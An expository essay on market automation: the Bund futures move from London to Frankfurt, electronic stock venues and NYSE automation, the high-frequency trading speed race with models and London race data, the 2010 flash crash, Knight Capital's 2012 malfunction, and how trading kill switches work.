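Futures traders prefer to trade where others do, because a large order moves the price less when many people are trading. Each firm that chose an exchange made that exchange more attractive to the others, so the firms' choices were strategic complements. The market could be stable with everyone trading in London or everyone trading in Frankfurt, so this preference alone doesn't explain why it moved from London to Frankfurt.

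Pirrong points to the cost of running a trading floor as the reason trade left London. Spreads don't explain the move, since London's were slightly narrower until about May 1998, when most of the trade had already gone. Price Waterhouse estimated that executing a contract by open outcry took about three times as much labor and equipment as doing it electronically. The DTB also charged lower fees. Both exchanges waived fees in late 1997, and when the waivers ended, the DTB abolished several membership charges and capped what any user paid for trading, so a large firm that had reached the cap paid no fees on further trades. LIFFE did not cut its own fees until the end of March.

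Low costs alone would not have been enough, because a new exchange with few orders is expensive to trade on. The DTB got its early orders from the German banks that owned it, and in 1997 its German members still did about 81 percent of its trading. It put screens in London in 1996 and in the United States in 1997. In October 1997, an order for 100 contracts still cost about $4 less per contract in London, counting both fees and the order's effect on the price. In November Frankfurt was slightly cheaper, and by January it was about 50 cents per contract cheaper for firms that reached the fee cap. Pirrong's method of estimating these costs probably exaggerates the differences for large orders, but the shift is consistent with the DTB's 17-point jump in market share in January.

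After that, staying in London became more expensive each month because other firms were leaving. Callaway (1998) reported in *Battle of the bourses* that traders in the Bund pit stopped for a moment of silence on June 5, 1998, when the June contract expired.

The London floor had been better for some purposes. Breedon and Holland found that in 1995 the average trade was 53 contracts in London and 20 in Frankfurt, and that trading shifted toward the floor when prices were volatile. Even after the DTB had captured the whole market, its spreads were slightly wider than London's had been in early 1997. A firm that valued the floor for large trades in a volatile market could not keep using it once everyone else had left.

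The same pull could also keep trading on the floor. In 1999, most traders of LIFFE's other big contracts, futures on short-term interest rates, stayed in the pits although they could have used screens. LIFFE's own electronic system won only about a quarter of trading in the sterling contract, according to The Independent's *Liffe clients stick with pits*. Eurex, as the DTB was called after it merged with a Swiss exchange, offered a future on euro interest rates free of charge and got about 12 percent of the market, The Independent reported. Some banks argued that these contracts were better suited to open outcry.

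LIFFE had said it would let the market choose between pits and screens. But after it lost £68 million in 1998, its board decided to move all trading in these contracts to screens on November 22, 1999, earlier than floor traders expected, according to FX Markets' *Liffe Announces Breakneck Switch To Electronic Trading*. Management closed these pits before customers had left them because losing the Bund had frightened the exchange, and nobody can know how long the pits would otherwise have lasted. LIFFE recovered as an electronic exchange and sold its system to exchanges in Chicago and Tokyo, according to FIA's *Liffe story remembering Sir Brian Williamson and his invaluable contribution*.

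### Island opens the market to programs

Nasdaq, the main American market for technology stocks, had shown prices on screens since 1971, but investors usually had to trade through its dealers. In the early 1990s stock prices moved in eighths of a dollar, and dealers in many stocks avoided the odd eighths, which kept their spreads at 25 cents or more when 12.5 cents was possible. The dealers later paid a reported $910 million to settle claims against them.

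Two outsiders launched Island, an electronic trading venue, in New York in February 1996. It let investors trade directly with each other. *Insurgent capitalism* (MacKenzie and Pardo-Guerra, 2014) traces how Island became the model for stock exchanges elsewhere. Older systems sent prices to a terminal for a person to read, so a programmer who wanted to trade automatically had to intercept the signals that drew the screen and send back imitation keystrokes. Island published every new order and cancellation as data that a program could use, and it took orders in a similar form. It answered a user in New York in about two thousandths of a second, while Instinet, an older electronic venue, could take two seconds.

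A program connected to Island could usually cancel a stale quote before anyone traded against it, which made market making much safer and let the program quote a narrower spread. Island also paid a tenth of a cent per share to traders whose waiting orders were filled, and charged a quarter of a cent per share to those who filled them. Its prices moved in steps of 1/256 of a dollar, so a program could offer a price less than half a cent better than a Nasdaq dealer's and take the next order. A dealer who worked by hand could match the price, but would then earn less to cover losses on stale quotes.

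Dealers lost their business gradually. In February 1998 they still had 78 percent of Nasdaq trading, while Island had 4 percent. Island's share was 9.6 percent in February 2002.

Other exchanges came under pressure too, because automated market makers narrowed spreads, which attracted orders. Archipelago, a rival in Chicago, could take a second or two to process an order. The founder of Tradebot, an automated trading firm, told Archipelago's chief economist that he could not manage his risk at that speed. The economist said he then spent about a hundred hours on the phone with him working out how to speed up the system. Instinet bought Island in 2002 and replaced its own matching software with a design close to Island's, and Nasdaq bought the combined business in 2005. By about 2008, a stock exchange in North America or Western Europe could hardly do without fast matching, data feeds that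 programs could read, and payments for orders that waited to be matched.

Not every market ended up this way. When MacKenzie and Pardo-Guerra wrote, a group of 21 dealers still dominated trading in US government bonds, which are at least as easy to trade as shares. They suggest this was because nobody like Island's founders had challenged those dealers and because the government relied on the dealers to bid at its auctions.

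### Prices in cents and automatic quotes

Regulators made American exchanges switch from fractions to cents in 2001. On the NYSE, the smallest price step had been a sixteenth of a dollar, or 6.25 cents. Before the switch, a rival who wanted to buy ahead of a market maker bidding $20 had to bid at least $20.0625. Afterwards, $20.01 was enough. A place in line was worth less, and a person had to revise quotes more often to keep it. The smallest possible spread also fell from 6.25 cents to one cent.

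The NYSE later told the SEC that quoting in cents had spread volume over more prices and made the average trade smaller. Manual traders therefore had to make more trades and could earn less on each. Because this pressure came from a rule, a firm could not avoid it by persuading its competitors to stay manual.

In early 2003 the NYSE automated its quotes. Specialists had published the best bid and offer for each stock by hand. Software now published a new quote whenever an order changed the book. Programs anywhere could react to each change at once, while people had more updates to read in the same time.

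### Regulation NMS and the end of the specialist

Most orders on the NYSE still went through a specialist. A rule generally stopped other exchanges from trading at a worse price than the NYSE was showing, even if a customer had to wait for a person on the floor to honor the NYSE's price. In 2005 the SEC adopted a replacement, the order-protection rule of Regulation NMS, which protected only quotes that a computer would fill immediately. It took effect in 2007.

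Suppose a specialist offered a stock by hand at $20.01, the best price in the country, and an electronic exchange offered it at $20.02. Under the older rule, the electronic exchange could not simply fill a buyer's order at $20.02. Under the new rule, it could ignore the specialist's offer unless the NYSE made that offer available for automatic execution.

The NYSE responded with its Hybrid Market, introduced in 2006 and 2007, which let most orders trade without a person and let specialists trade through algorithms. The SEC (2006) also approved the exchange's request to loosen the trading rules for specialists. Until then, specialists had generally needed a floor official's permission to add to a holding by paying more than the last price. The exchange argued that this had worked at a manual pace, but that nobody could now follow every price change or stop trading to call an official over.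 For heavily traded stocks, the new rules removed the need for permission and instead required specialists to trade in the other direction afterwards.

The only public commenter objected that an algorithm could easily check each trade against the old standard, and that specialists still had information others lacked. The first point seems right, since a program can compare two prices quickly. But the SEC accepted that specialists faced faster competitors with no such restrictions, and it also stopped requiring them to justify every trade as necessary.

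NYSE specialists never regained their position. The exchange handled about 79 percent of trading in its own listed stocks in January 2005, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010). By September 2010 its share was about 26 percent, according to a speech by the SEC's chair covered in ThinkAdvisor's *Market Structure Is the Topic for SEC Speech* (2010). In 2008 the exchange replaced specialists with "designated market makers", who did not see incoming orders before everyone else, as specialists had. The average time to execute a trade on the exchange fell from over ten seconds in 2005 to a fraction of a second in 2009.

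The NYSE automated but still lost most of its market. Automation made it only one of several fast exchanges, and orders went to whichever had the best price at that moment. It might have lost even more by staying manual, since its quotes would have had no protection.

### Whether automation simply worked better

Firms may have automated because the results were better, regardless of what their rivals did. Vahey and Oppenheimer make this case in *The Need For Speed*, a report for the think tank Third Way. They note that spreads had sometimes been as wide as 25 cents and later fell to little more than one cent for large American stocks, which saved money for pension funds and other investors. But automation may not explain all of that narrowing, because Nasdaq's dealers also stopped colluding in those years, and the switch to prices in cents made a one-cent spread possible.

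The best evidence comes from the NYSE's switch to automatic quotes in 2003, because the exchange did not switch every stock at once. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2011), in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?*, used the staggered start to separate cause from effect. A simple comparison would not do, since programs may narrow spreads but may also prefer stocks whose spreads are already narrow. They had no direct record of which orders came from programs, so they used electronic message traffic, adjusted for the amount of trading, as a proxy. Their basic equation is:

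$$L_{it} = \alpha_i + \gamma_t + \beta A_{it} + \delta' X_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here $L_{it}$ is a measure such as the spread for stock $i$ on day $t$, and $A_{it}$ is the amount of algorithmic trading. The term $\alpha_i$ allows for lasting differences between stocks, $\gamma_t$ for anything that affected all stocks that day, and $X_{it}$ for other characteristics such as volatility. The last term is the residual. The estimate of $\beta$ uses only the variation in algorithmic trading predicted by the switch to automatic quotes, which in effect compares stocks that had switched with stocks still waiting.

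Spreads narrowed, especially for large stocks. Market makers also lost less to better-informed traders, because prices adjusted to news more through revised quotes and less through trades against stale ones. This is consistent with programs keeping their quotes up to date.

The design has a weakness, because automatic quotes may have narrowed spreads directly by replacing quotes that a specialist had been slow to update. The estimate would then overstate the effect of algorithmic traders. This hardly matters to an investor buying shares, since both changes replaced manual work with software. A more important limitation is that spreads measure what customers pay rather than market makers' profits. Spreads would have been just as narrow if all market makers had automated and ended up with lower profits.

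### Pressure from rivals and pressure from rules

The Bund contest resembled a trap because nobody could stay on the floor alone. But returning to London together would have meant going back to a more expensive way of trading, so most users had little reason to want it. The floor traders did want it, because they had lost their living. It seems to me that a better technology replaced a worse one, and that traders' need to trade where others did first delayed the change and then made it very sudden.

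Nasdaq's dealers came closer to a prisoner's dilemma. They earned more when all of them kept spreads wide, but each could gain by undercutting the rest. By keeping spreads wide, they were also colluding against their customers, and Island, an electronic trading network, helped end that collusion.

Much of the pressure on NYSE specialists to automate came from regulation. Pricing stocks in cents instead of fractions made each trade less profitable. The SEC's Regulation NMS then removed protection from any quote that depended on a person, which let faster exchanges ignore a slow quote even when its price was better. A different rule could have let manual quoting last longer, but everyone else would have had to wait for those quotes.

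The competition among firms that had already automated looks most like a trap. In about 2002, Tradebot found that its orders took roughly a hundredth of a second to travel from Kansas City to New York, which put it at a disadvantage, so it moved its computers into Island's building. Its customers can hardly have noticed the difference, and the advantage lasted only until other firms moved in too. The firms then competed over microseconds.

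## The race for trading speed since 2005: theory and measurements

In 2010 Spread Networks finished a fiber-optic cable between Chicago, where index futures trade, and New York, where stocks trade. Older cables followed railroad tracks and went around mountains, but this one ran in a nearly straight line. It cost an estimated $300 million and shortened a message's round trip from 16 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) to 13. An early draft of *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2013) quotes an industry observer who said that anyone active in both markets "has to be on this line, or they're dead." By the time of the draft, microwave links had cut the round trip to 8.5 milliseconds and made the cable obsolete.

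The cable's natural customers were high-frequency trading (HFT) firms, which make money by using automated trading to react faster than others. By the late 2000s, such firms had taken over market making on most exchanges, according to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026). If the observer was right, a firm that declined to pay for the newest link would soon have had to exit.

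### A prize that did not shrink

One of the trades that motivated the cable was a simplified form of index arbitrage. A future on the S&P 500 trades in Chicago, and a fund that owns the index's stocks trades in New York like a single share. An arbitrage trader can therefore buy the fund and sell the future without trading hundreds of stocks.

Over an hour or even a minute, the prices of the future and the fund move together almost perfectly. Budish and colleagues examined them using exchange data from 2005 to 2011, accurate to the millisecond. In 2011, the correlation between their price changes was only about 0.1 over ten milliseconds and close to zero over one millisecond. This happens because each security has its own order book, and nothing makes the two books change at the same instant. On one afternoon in 2011, the future jumped about 2.5 index points, and for the few milliseconds before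 the fund's price moved, anyone fast enough could buy the fund at the old price.

Such openings appeared about a thousand times a day and were worth roughly $75 million a year. Their median duration fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 milliseconds in 2011. Light takes about 4 milliseconds to travel between the two cities, so by 2011 there was little time left to save. But the median profit per unit traded stayed at about 0.08 index points throughout. The number of openings rose and fell with the market's volatility, and competition did not appear to reduce it.

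Arbitrage profits normally shrink as more firms chase them. Here competition shortened the time in which a firm could earn the profit but did not reduce the profit itself. The figures come from prices, not firms' accounts, so they show the profit available to the winners before equipment costs.

### Why the market maker loses to equally fast rivals

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in the published version of *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blame the race for speed on the way exchanges process orders. Their model leaves out the usual reasons for a bid-ask spread. Nobody has private information, holding stock costs nothing, and every trading firm sees the same public signal of a stock's true value at the same moment. Investors arrive at random to buy or sell. Under these assumptions, competition between market makers should push the spread to zero.

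Suppose again that a market maker is bidding $20.00 and asking $20.02 when public news raises the stock's value from $20.01 to $20.10. The market maker immediately sends a message to cancel its old ask, and at the same instant every other trading firm sends an order to buy at $20.02. The exchange handles messages one at a time, so if the market maker and three rivals are equally fast, the cancellation comes first only a quarter of the time. The rest of the time, a rival buys at $20.02 and the market maker loses eight cents a share, even though it had the news just as early and its equipment was just as good. Traders call this sniping, and economists call it latency arbitrage.

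The amount at stake in these races, per minute, is

$$L = \lambda_{\text{jump}} \cdot \Pr\left(J > \tfrac{s}{2}\right) \cdot E\left(J - \tfrac{s}{2} \,\middle|\, J > \tfrac{s}{2}\right)$$

Here $\lambda_{\text{jump}}$ is how often news moves the value, $J$ is the size of the move, and $s$ is the spread. A move smaller than half the spread does not start a race, because trading against the old quote would still be unprofitable.

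Investors arrive at rate $\lambda_{\text{invest}}$ and each pays half the spread. With $N$ equally fast firms, the market maker earns that income and loses a race $(N-1)/N$ of the time, while each sniper wins $1/N$ of the time. Any firm can switch from one role to the other, so both must pay the same:

$$\lambda_{\text{invest}} \cdot \frac{s}{2} - \frac{N-1}{N} L = \frac{1}{N} L$$

Adding the market maker's losses to both sides gives the first equilibrium condition:

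$$\lambda_{\text{invest}} \cdot \frac{s}{2} = L$$

Investors pay the whole amount at stake, including the share the market maker saves by cancelling in time, because the market maker would earn more as a sniper if it did not receive that share too.

The second condition comes from entry. Firms keep joining until a firm's share of the prize, $L/N$, equals what it spends on speed, $c$. Budish (2023) puts the two conditions side by side in *Viewpoint*, a talk on market design, and together they give

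$$\lambda_{\text{invest}} \cdot \frac{s}{2} = L = N \cdot c$$

Suppose each quote is for 100 shares, eight investors trade every minute, and once a minute news moves the value up or down by nine cents. With a two-cent spread, each investor pays one cent a share, or $1, for a total of $8 a minute. Each race is worth nine cents a share less the one-cent half-spread, which is also $8 a minute. Because the two amounts are equal, two cents is the equilibrium spread. If staying fast costs a firm $2 a minute in this stock, there is room for four firms, one market maker and three snipers. The market maker collects $8 a minute from investors, loses $6 on average in races and keeps $2. Each sniper wins a quarter of the races, worth $2 a minute on average. All four firms spend their $2 on speed, so the investors' $8 goes entirely to equipment.

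The first condition does not depend on how fast the firms are. If all four replace a 13-millisecond link with an 8.5-millisecond one, they win the same share of the same races at the same spread, as the Chicago and New York prices suggest. Cheaper technology doesn't help investors either. If the cost fell to $1 a minute, eight firms would race instead of four, and their total spending would still be $8 a minute.

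This also means a pact among the firms to stop buying faster equipment would save them money without narrowing the spread, since somebody's message would still arrive first. For that reason, Budish, Cramton and Shim propose batch auctions, which collect orders over a short interval and trade them together at one price.

### What happens to a firm that stops paying for speed

The 2013 draft describes the race as a prisoner's dilemma, as does *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*. The numbers above bear this out if entry has not yet used up the profits. Suppose speed costs $1.50 a minute and only four firms are able to trade. The table shows one firm's profit in dollars per minute:

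| | Other three do not pay for speed | Other three pay |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm does not pay** | 2.00 | 0 |
| **Firm pays** | 6.50 | 0.50 |

If nobody pays, the four firms are still equally fast and share the $8, getting $2 each. If only one firm pays, it takes the full $8. If all four pay, each still gets $2 but spends $1.50. Each firm does better by paying, whether or not the others pay, although all four would earn more if none of them paid.

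The gain from paying also falls as rivals become fast, from $4.50 when no rival is fast to 50 cents when all three are. A firm's spending on speed is therefore a strategic substitute for its rivals' spending, which limits how many firms will race. At $2 a minute, the fourth firm is indifferent between paying and not paying, and a fifth would lose 40 cents.

Suppose only the market maker stops paying the $2 for speed. It still quotes $20.00 and $20.02, and investors still trade with it because they care about the price, not how quickly it can cancel. It still collects $8 a minute, but it now loses every race instead of three out of four, which costs it $8. It therefore breaks even, as it did when it earned $2 and spent $2 on speed. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, show that, in general, the spread at which fast firms are indifferent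 between quoting and sniping is also the spread at which a slow firm breaks even.

So in the model, a firm can decline to race and survive, but the race continues without it. The remaining three firms each win a third of the prize, or $2.67, so racing becomes more profitable for them and a newcomer has a reason to take the fourth place.

The result requires that the firm be slow only compared with its rivals. Its software must still correct the quote long before the next investor arrives. The firm can therefore give up its microwave link, but it can't go back to having people manage its quotes.

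The example also ignores time priority among firms that quote the same price. Budish lists the race to be first in line separately. A slower firm tends to be further back in the line, and on a quiet day investors' orders may run out before reaching its quote.

### Counting races in London

Ordinary market data cannot show a race directly, because it records only messages that changed the order book. It omits failed attempts, such as a sniper's order that arrives too late or a market maker's request to cancel a quote that somebody has already taken. Aquilina and colleagues obtained these missing messages from the London Stock Exchange through a legal request by Britain's financial regulator. Their data included every message between traders and the exchange for 350 large stocks over 43 trading days in the autumn of 2015, about 2.2 billion in all, with times accurate to a microsecond (a millionth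 of a second).

They counted a race when at least two participants acted on the same stock at the same price and on the same side. At least one had to be trying to trade against a quote, one had to succeed and one had to fail. The second participant's message also had to arrive too soon to be a reaction to the first. They set that limit by adding the exchange's response time, typically about 150 microseconds, to the fastest response they saw from a trader, 29 microseconds, and capped the total at 500 microseconds.

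The average stock in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. Most commonly, the winner beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4 percent of races, the loser had reached the exchange first but fell behind inside the exchange's computers. A stock's races together took up 0.043 seconds of an eight-and-a-half-hour day, yet about 22 percent of the day's trading by value took place in them. Coincidence cannot explain the number of races, because if messages had arrived at random, even at the pace of the busiest half hour, two would have come as close together as in a race only about 13 times a day.

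Six firms won 82 percent of the races, and the same six accounted for about 85 percent of the losses. That fits the model well. A few firms are so evenly matched that luck often decides which of them wins, and no other firm is fast enough to compete.

The original model is less accurate about who races whom. In it, the market maker rushes to cancel, but only about a tenth of London's races ended with a successful cancellation, and the average race contained three attempts to trade and 0.4 attempts to cancel. Most commonly, one of the most aggressive of the six firms traded against a quote from someone outside the six. This looks more like the version of the model in which the market maker is slow and always loses.

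### What the races cost

The average race was worth about half a tick, or roughly £2. A tick is the smallest step by which a price can move. In 29 percent of races, the winner had a loss ten seconds later because of where prices had moved, so some races begin with a signal that turns out to be wrong.

Small sums add up over 71,000 races a day. Aquilina and colleagues put the total at 0.42 basis points (hundredths of a percent) of all trading, or £42 for every £1 million traded. Counting only trades outside races, where investors ultimately bear the cost, it was £53 per million. They compare this with the effective spread, which is the gap between the price an investor pays and the midpoint of the quotes:

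$$\text{Possible saving} = \frac{\text{race profits}}{\text{effective spread paid outside races}} \approx \frac{0.53}{3.2} \approx 17\%$$

This narrowing is a prediction from the model and has not been observed. It assumes that market makers freed from sniping would pass the whole saving on to investors. The size of the saving also depends heavily on what counts as a race. It is 7 percent with a time limit of 50 microseconds and 42 percent with a limit of 3 milliseconds, because the longer limit includes slower competitors. The cost matters to a large fund even at the low end of this range, but an ordinary saver would find it hard to notice even at the high end.

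For Britain as a whole, the same method gives a prize of about £60 million a year. For the world's stock exchanges in 2018, it gives about $5 billion, with a range from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. The world figure is based on nine weeks of data from one country and does not adjust for differences between markets. It is probably too low in some respects, since American stocks trade on many more exchanges than British ones and each extra exchange gives traders another stale quote to snipe. It also leaves out futures, bonds and currencies.

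All these figures measure the prize, but the claim of waste is about what firms spend to win it. The two amounts are equal only if firms can enter freely until no profit is left. Where six firms win four fifths of the races, some of the prize may be profit. An earlier study of Swedish data, which Aquilina and colleagues cite, found that faster high-frequency firms earned significantly more than slower ones.

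Brolley and Zoican (2019), in *Liquid speed*, cite an estimate that exchanges collected between $874 million and $1,024 million in 2018 from traders who paid to place their computers next to the exchange's own. Exchanges also have to pay for enough capacity to handle short bursts of messages, and Brolley and Zoican roughly estimate that as much as 90 percent of it is idle for 90 percent of the day. Trading firms also pay for microwave towers, custom chips and the engineers who run them, and nobody has published a total.

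### Measurements since then

More recent work suggests that the races continue, but none of the studies below has a record of failed attempts like the one from London. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) examined the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's public data feed and found orders reaching the exchange's computers microseconds apart, the same timescale as the London races. It presents races as the leading explanation but not a proven one, because the feed omits failed attempts.

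*Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* (2026) found that the times between consecutive order book events cluster sharply at about 29 microseconds. The paper interprets this as the fastest possible reaction time, almost all of which is a message's travel time out of the exchange and back. The trading firm's own decision takes only a few microseconds. If so, a firm has very little left to gain from a faster program, and the remaining competition is over wires, chips and position.

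Another approach counts stale quotes instead of races. *Data-Driven Measures of High-Frequency Trading* (2026) records an opportunity whenever the midpoint between bid and ask jumps more than a cent beyond the previous best quote. Any researcher with ordinary price data can compute this measure for any stock. But the count includes jumps that nobody could have exploited, and it doesn't distinguish a race from one well-informed trader acting alone.

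### Whether anyone benefits from more speed

In the model of Budish, Cramton and Shim, the number of investors who want to trade is fixed, so speed cannot create additional trades. If that number is not fixed, some of the spending on speed may be useful.

In Biais, Foucault and Moinas's model, institutions buy too much speed, but some speed is worthwhile because it lets them complete trades they would otherwise have missed. In the same model, banning fast trading outright does worse than running two markets, one that admits fast traders and one that excludes them.

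Bongaerts, Kong and Van Achter argue that speed on one side of a trade makes speed on the other side more valuable. A market maker that posts new quotes quickly gives other traders more to trade with, and traders who notice new quotes quickly make them more worthwhile to post. Because each side's spending on speed helps the other, firms are pushed toward spending too little, while competition within each side pushes them toward spending too much. These effects can offset each other, so firms that keep getting faster are not necessarily in a costly race.

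*High-Frequency Trading and Market Performance* (Baldauf and Mollner, 2020) models a different trade-off. In the model, faster trading narrows spreads because market makers can react before an informed trader has finished buying. But the informed trader then earns less from research and does less of it, so prices contain less information.

*Low Latency Trading on Macroeconomic Announcements* (2021) contrasts the waste of the race with evidence that high-frequency firms make prices more accurate. One study it cites found that these firms tend to trade in the direction of lasting price changes and against temporary pricing errors.

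Much of this disagreement depends on how large a gain in speed is being discussed. A quote that updates in a hundredth of a second instead of ten seconds clearly helps investors, and the New York Stock Exchange's switch to automatic quotes in 2003 narrowed spreads. It is much harder to see who completes an extra trade because a quote arrived ten microseconds sooner. Brolley and Zoican give further reason for doubt, reporting that the number of shares on offer near the best price fell when Nasdaq cut its response time from microseconds to nanoseconds, and that trading becomes cheaper when rain disrupts the microwave links between Chicago and New York.

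The rain comes close to a joint pause, since it slows every firm that uses microwave links at once. Yet the basic model predicts no change in the spread when all firms slow down equally. The spread probably narrowed because only some firms had microwave links, and the rain removed their speed advantage over firms using cable.

### Slower quotes, mergers and departures

In the London data, firms responded to the race in different ways. Four of the six fastest firms were mainly snipers, taking five times as much in races as they offered. The other two combined sniping with posting quotes. These two made 61 percent of the successful cancellations and supplied 31 percent of the shares that snipers took. Participants outside the top six supplied 58 percent of those shares.

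These slower participants tried to cancel in fewer than 8 percent of the races that involved their quotes, against 35 percent for the top six. Aquilina and colleagues suspect that by the time a slower firm notices its quote is stale, it has already heard that somebody traded against it. The firm may accept the loss of half a tick per race as a cost of doing business.

They also worked out what each group earned from its quotes, by comparing the price of each trade with the midpoint ten seconds later. The figures are in basis points:

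| | In races | Outside races | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Six fastest firms** | −1.70 | +0.35 | −0.09 |
| **Everyone else** | −1.93 | +0.15 | −0.30 |

Being slower therefore cost about 0.2 basis points, or some £22 for every £1 million traded, before counting what the fast firms spent on speed. This is the nearest thing to a test of the observer's warning about the cable, and the penalty is far from deadly. But "everyone else" is a mixed group that probably includes pension funds, whose brokers post quotes to save part of the spread on shares the funds meant to buy anyway. The funds can tolerate a small loss on each quote that a market maker with no other income couldn't. The data don't show how many slow market makers were in the group, or whether they made money.

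Other firms merged or left. Getco, one of the largest high-frequency traders, merged in 2013 with Knight Capital, which had nearly failed after a software error. Virtu bought the combined company in 2017 for about $1.4 billion. That year the Chicago firm DRW also bought RGM Advisors, and Teza Technologies sold its high-frequency business to Quantlab to focus on managing outside investors' money. The network company Zayo agreed to buy Spread Networks for $127 million, less than half the reported cost of Spread's cable.

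We would expect firms to consolidate when speed is a fixed cost, because a merger lets two firms share one set of links and chips. The timing also fits the second equilibrium condition, under which a smaller prize supports fewer firms. Aquilina and colleagues' estimate of the prize in Britain fell from £63 million in 2016 to £51 million in 2017. Still, a handful of deals can have many causes, and Knight's troubles had little to do with being slow. Teza came closest to deliberately withdrawing from the race, but even it kept trading by computer, at a pace where a few microseconds mattered less.

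## Emergency stops: circuit breakers and kill switches, mainly since 2010

On May 6, 2010, many American trading firms switched off their programs within minutes of each other. Nobody had ordered them to, and rivals' programs did not prevent them from doing so. Stopping protected the firms, but hundreds of stocks lost nearly all their buyers. Regulators responded with rules about which firms must be able to stop a program and when everyone must stop together.

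### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

By 2:42 that afternoon, the Dow was about 3.9 percent below its previous close. It fell another 573 points in the next five minutes, for a total drop of 9.16 percent, according to Senate testimony by Schapiro (2010), then chair of the SEC. It recovered most of the sudden drop within about twenty minutes.

In a joint report that autumn, the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, traced the fall to a mutual fund company that wanted to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (a small version of the S&P 500 future) worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency firms bought some of the contracts and soon began selling them, often to each other. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200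 more than they sold. This trading raised the volume, so the fund company's program sold faster. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues conclude in *The Flash Crash* that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash.

At 2:45:28 New York time, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where the contract trades, stopped everyone from trading it for five seconds. According to CME Group, the price had just dropped 12.75 points in about half a second, and the spread had widened from a quarter of a point to 6.5 points. When trading resumed, the spread was a quarter of a point again, and the price went on to rise by more than 40 points. Noll (2010), an executive of Nasdaq's parent company, called the pause "effectively, a market-wide halt" because CME handled nearly all trading in S&P 500 futures.

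Exchanges had no common pause for trading in individual stocks. The NYSE slowed trading in some of its stocks, but other exchanges could bypass its quotes and keep trading. Meanwhile, many firms' programs paused when they reached preset limits. According to the joint report, the firms then had to decide whether to resume. They worried that their price data might be wrong, that they had already taken on too much risk, and that exchanges might later cancel trades made at extreme prices.

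The risk that exchanges would cancel trades was a good reason not to buy, even at a bargain price. Suppose a market maker buys 1,000 shares at $15, minutes after the stock traded at $40, and then sells them at $38. If the exchange cancels the purchase but lets the sale stand, the market maker has sold shares it does not own and must buy them back at $40, for a loss of $2,000. The exchanges did cancel trades at prices 60 percent or more away from those just before the crash, but firms did not know the cutoff while they were trading.

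Some market makers stopped offering realistic prices and met their duty to quote with "stub quotes", such as a bid of one cent, that nobody was supposed to accept. With no other buyers left, sell orders reached these quotes. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 stocks and funds were made at prices at least 60 percent away from their earlier values, some at a penny or less and others at $100,000. The SEC approved a ban on stub quotes that November.

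Each firm that paused gave the others more reason to pause. With fewer buyers left, any firm still bidding would receive more of the sell orders and have more trouble reselling the shares. Pausing was therefore a strategic complement that afternoon, whereas the usual fear is that a firm that stops will lose out to those that continue. The joint report found that a few firms went back to trading by hand but could cover only some of their stocks.

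When market makers paused on their own, they worsened the imbalance between buyers and sellers, because they removed bids while sell orders kept arriving. CME's pause eased the imbalance by stopping both buying and selling, which gave buyers time to return before the next sale. The recovery could have been a coincidence, but the price rose even though the fund company's program, the original seller, kept selling until about 2:51.

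### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of trading in listed American stocks. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how, on August 1, 2012, the firm lost control of the program that sent its orders to exchanges. The program split each customer's order into smaller ones. An old function called Power Peg also did this, and a counter stopped it once the smaller orders had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter elsewhere in the program without retesting Power Peg, which would now send orders indefinitely if it were switched back on.

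In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a new NYSE trading program for small investors. The SEC had approved the program on July 3, and it would start on August 1. Knight's programmers reused the setting that had once activated Power Peg and meant to delete the old code. But a technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers, and nobody checked.

At about 8:01 a.m. on August 1, Knight's systems began emailing staff about an error, "Power Peg disabled", and sent 97 such messages before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the open, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, while the eighth ran Power Peg.

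Senior staff soon saw a large position building in an account that collected trades from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the trades came from. The account had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not block any orders. Knight's main risk monitor did not show the limits or raise an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The technology staff searched for the fault while the program was still connected to the market. They removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which then began to run Power Peg as well.

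In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. It ended up with about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and short positions of about $3.15 billion in 74 others. In 37 stocks, Knight did more than half of the trading and the price moved by more than 10 percent. Knight eventually lost more than $460 million from the malfunction.

The order-sending program normally accounted for about 1 percent of trading in listed American stocks. Turning it off for the morning would have sent some business to rivals, but that business could hardly have been worth $10 million a minute, so pressure from rivals is a poor explanation for the delay. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, although one of its trading groups already had an automatic shutdown for strategies that lost too much.

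Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when its market-making desk accidentally used test data to produce real quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without asking whether other systems could fail in a similar way. In October 2013 it agreed to pay $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under its market access rule (SEC, 2013).

### What a kill switch does

In trading, the term "kill switch" refers specifically to a control that cancels one firm's open orders and blocks new ones. Proposals for AI agents have borrowed the term.

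A kill switch can be triggered by a preset limit or by a person at the trading firm, the broker that connects it to the market, or the exchange. The system then cancels orders still waiting in the book, either all of them or only those from a particular program, trader, desk or client, and rejects new orders until an authorized person restores access. The switch does not undo completed trades, so the firm still owns what it has bought and owes what it has sold short. Someone then has to reduce those positions by hand or with another program.

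For Knight, the block on new orders would have mattered most. If its unwanted positions had grown at a steady pace, a switch used after five minutes would still have left it with about $740 million of them, instead of $6.65 billion.

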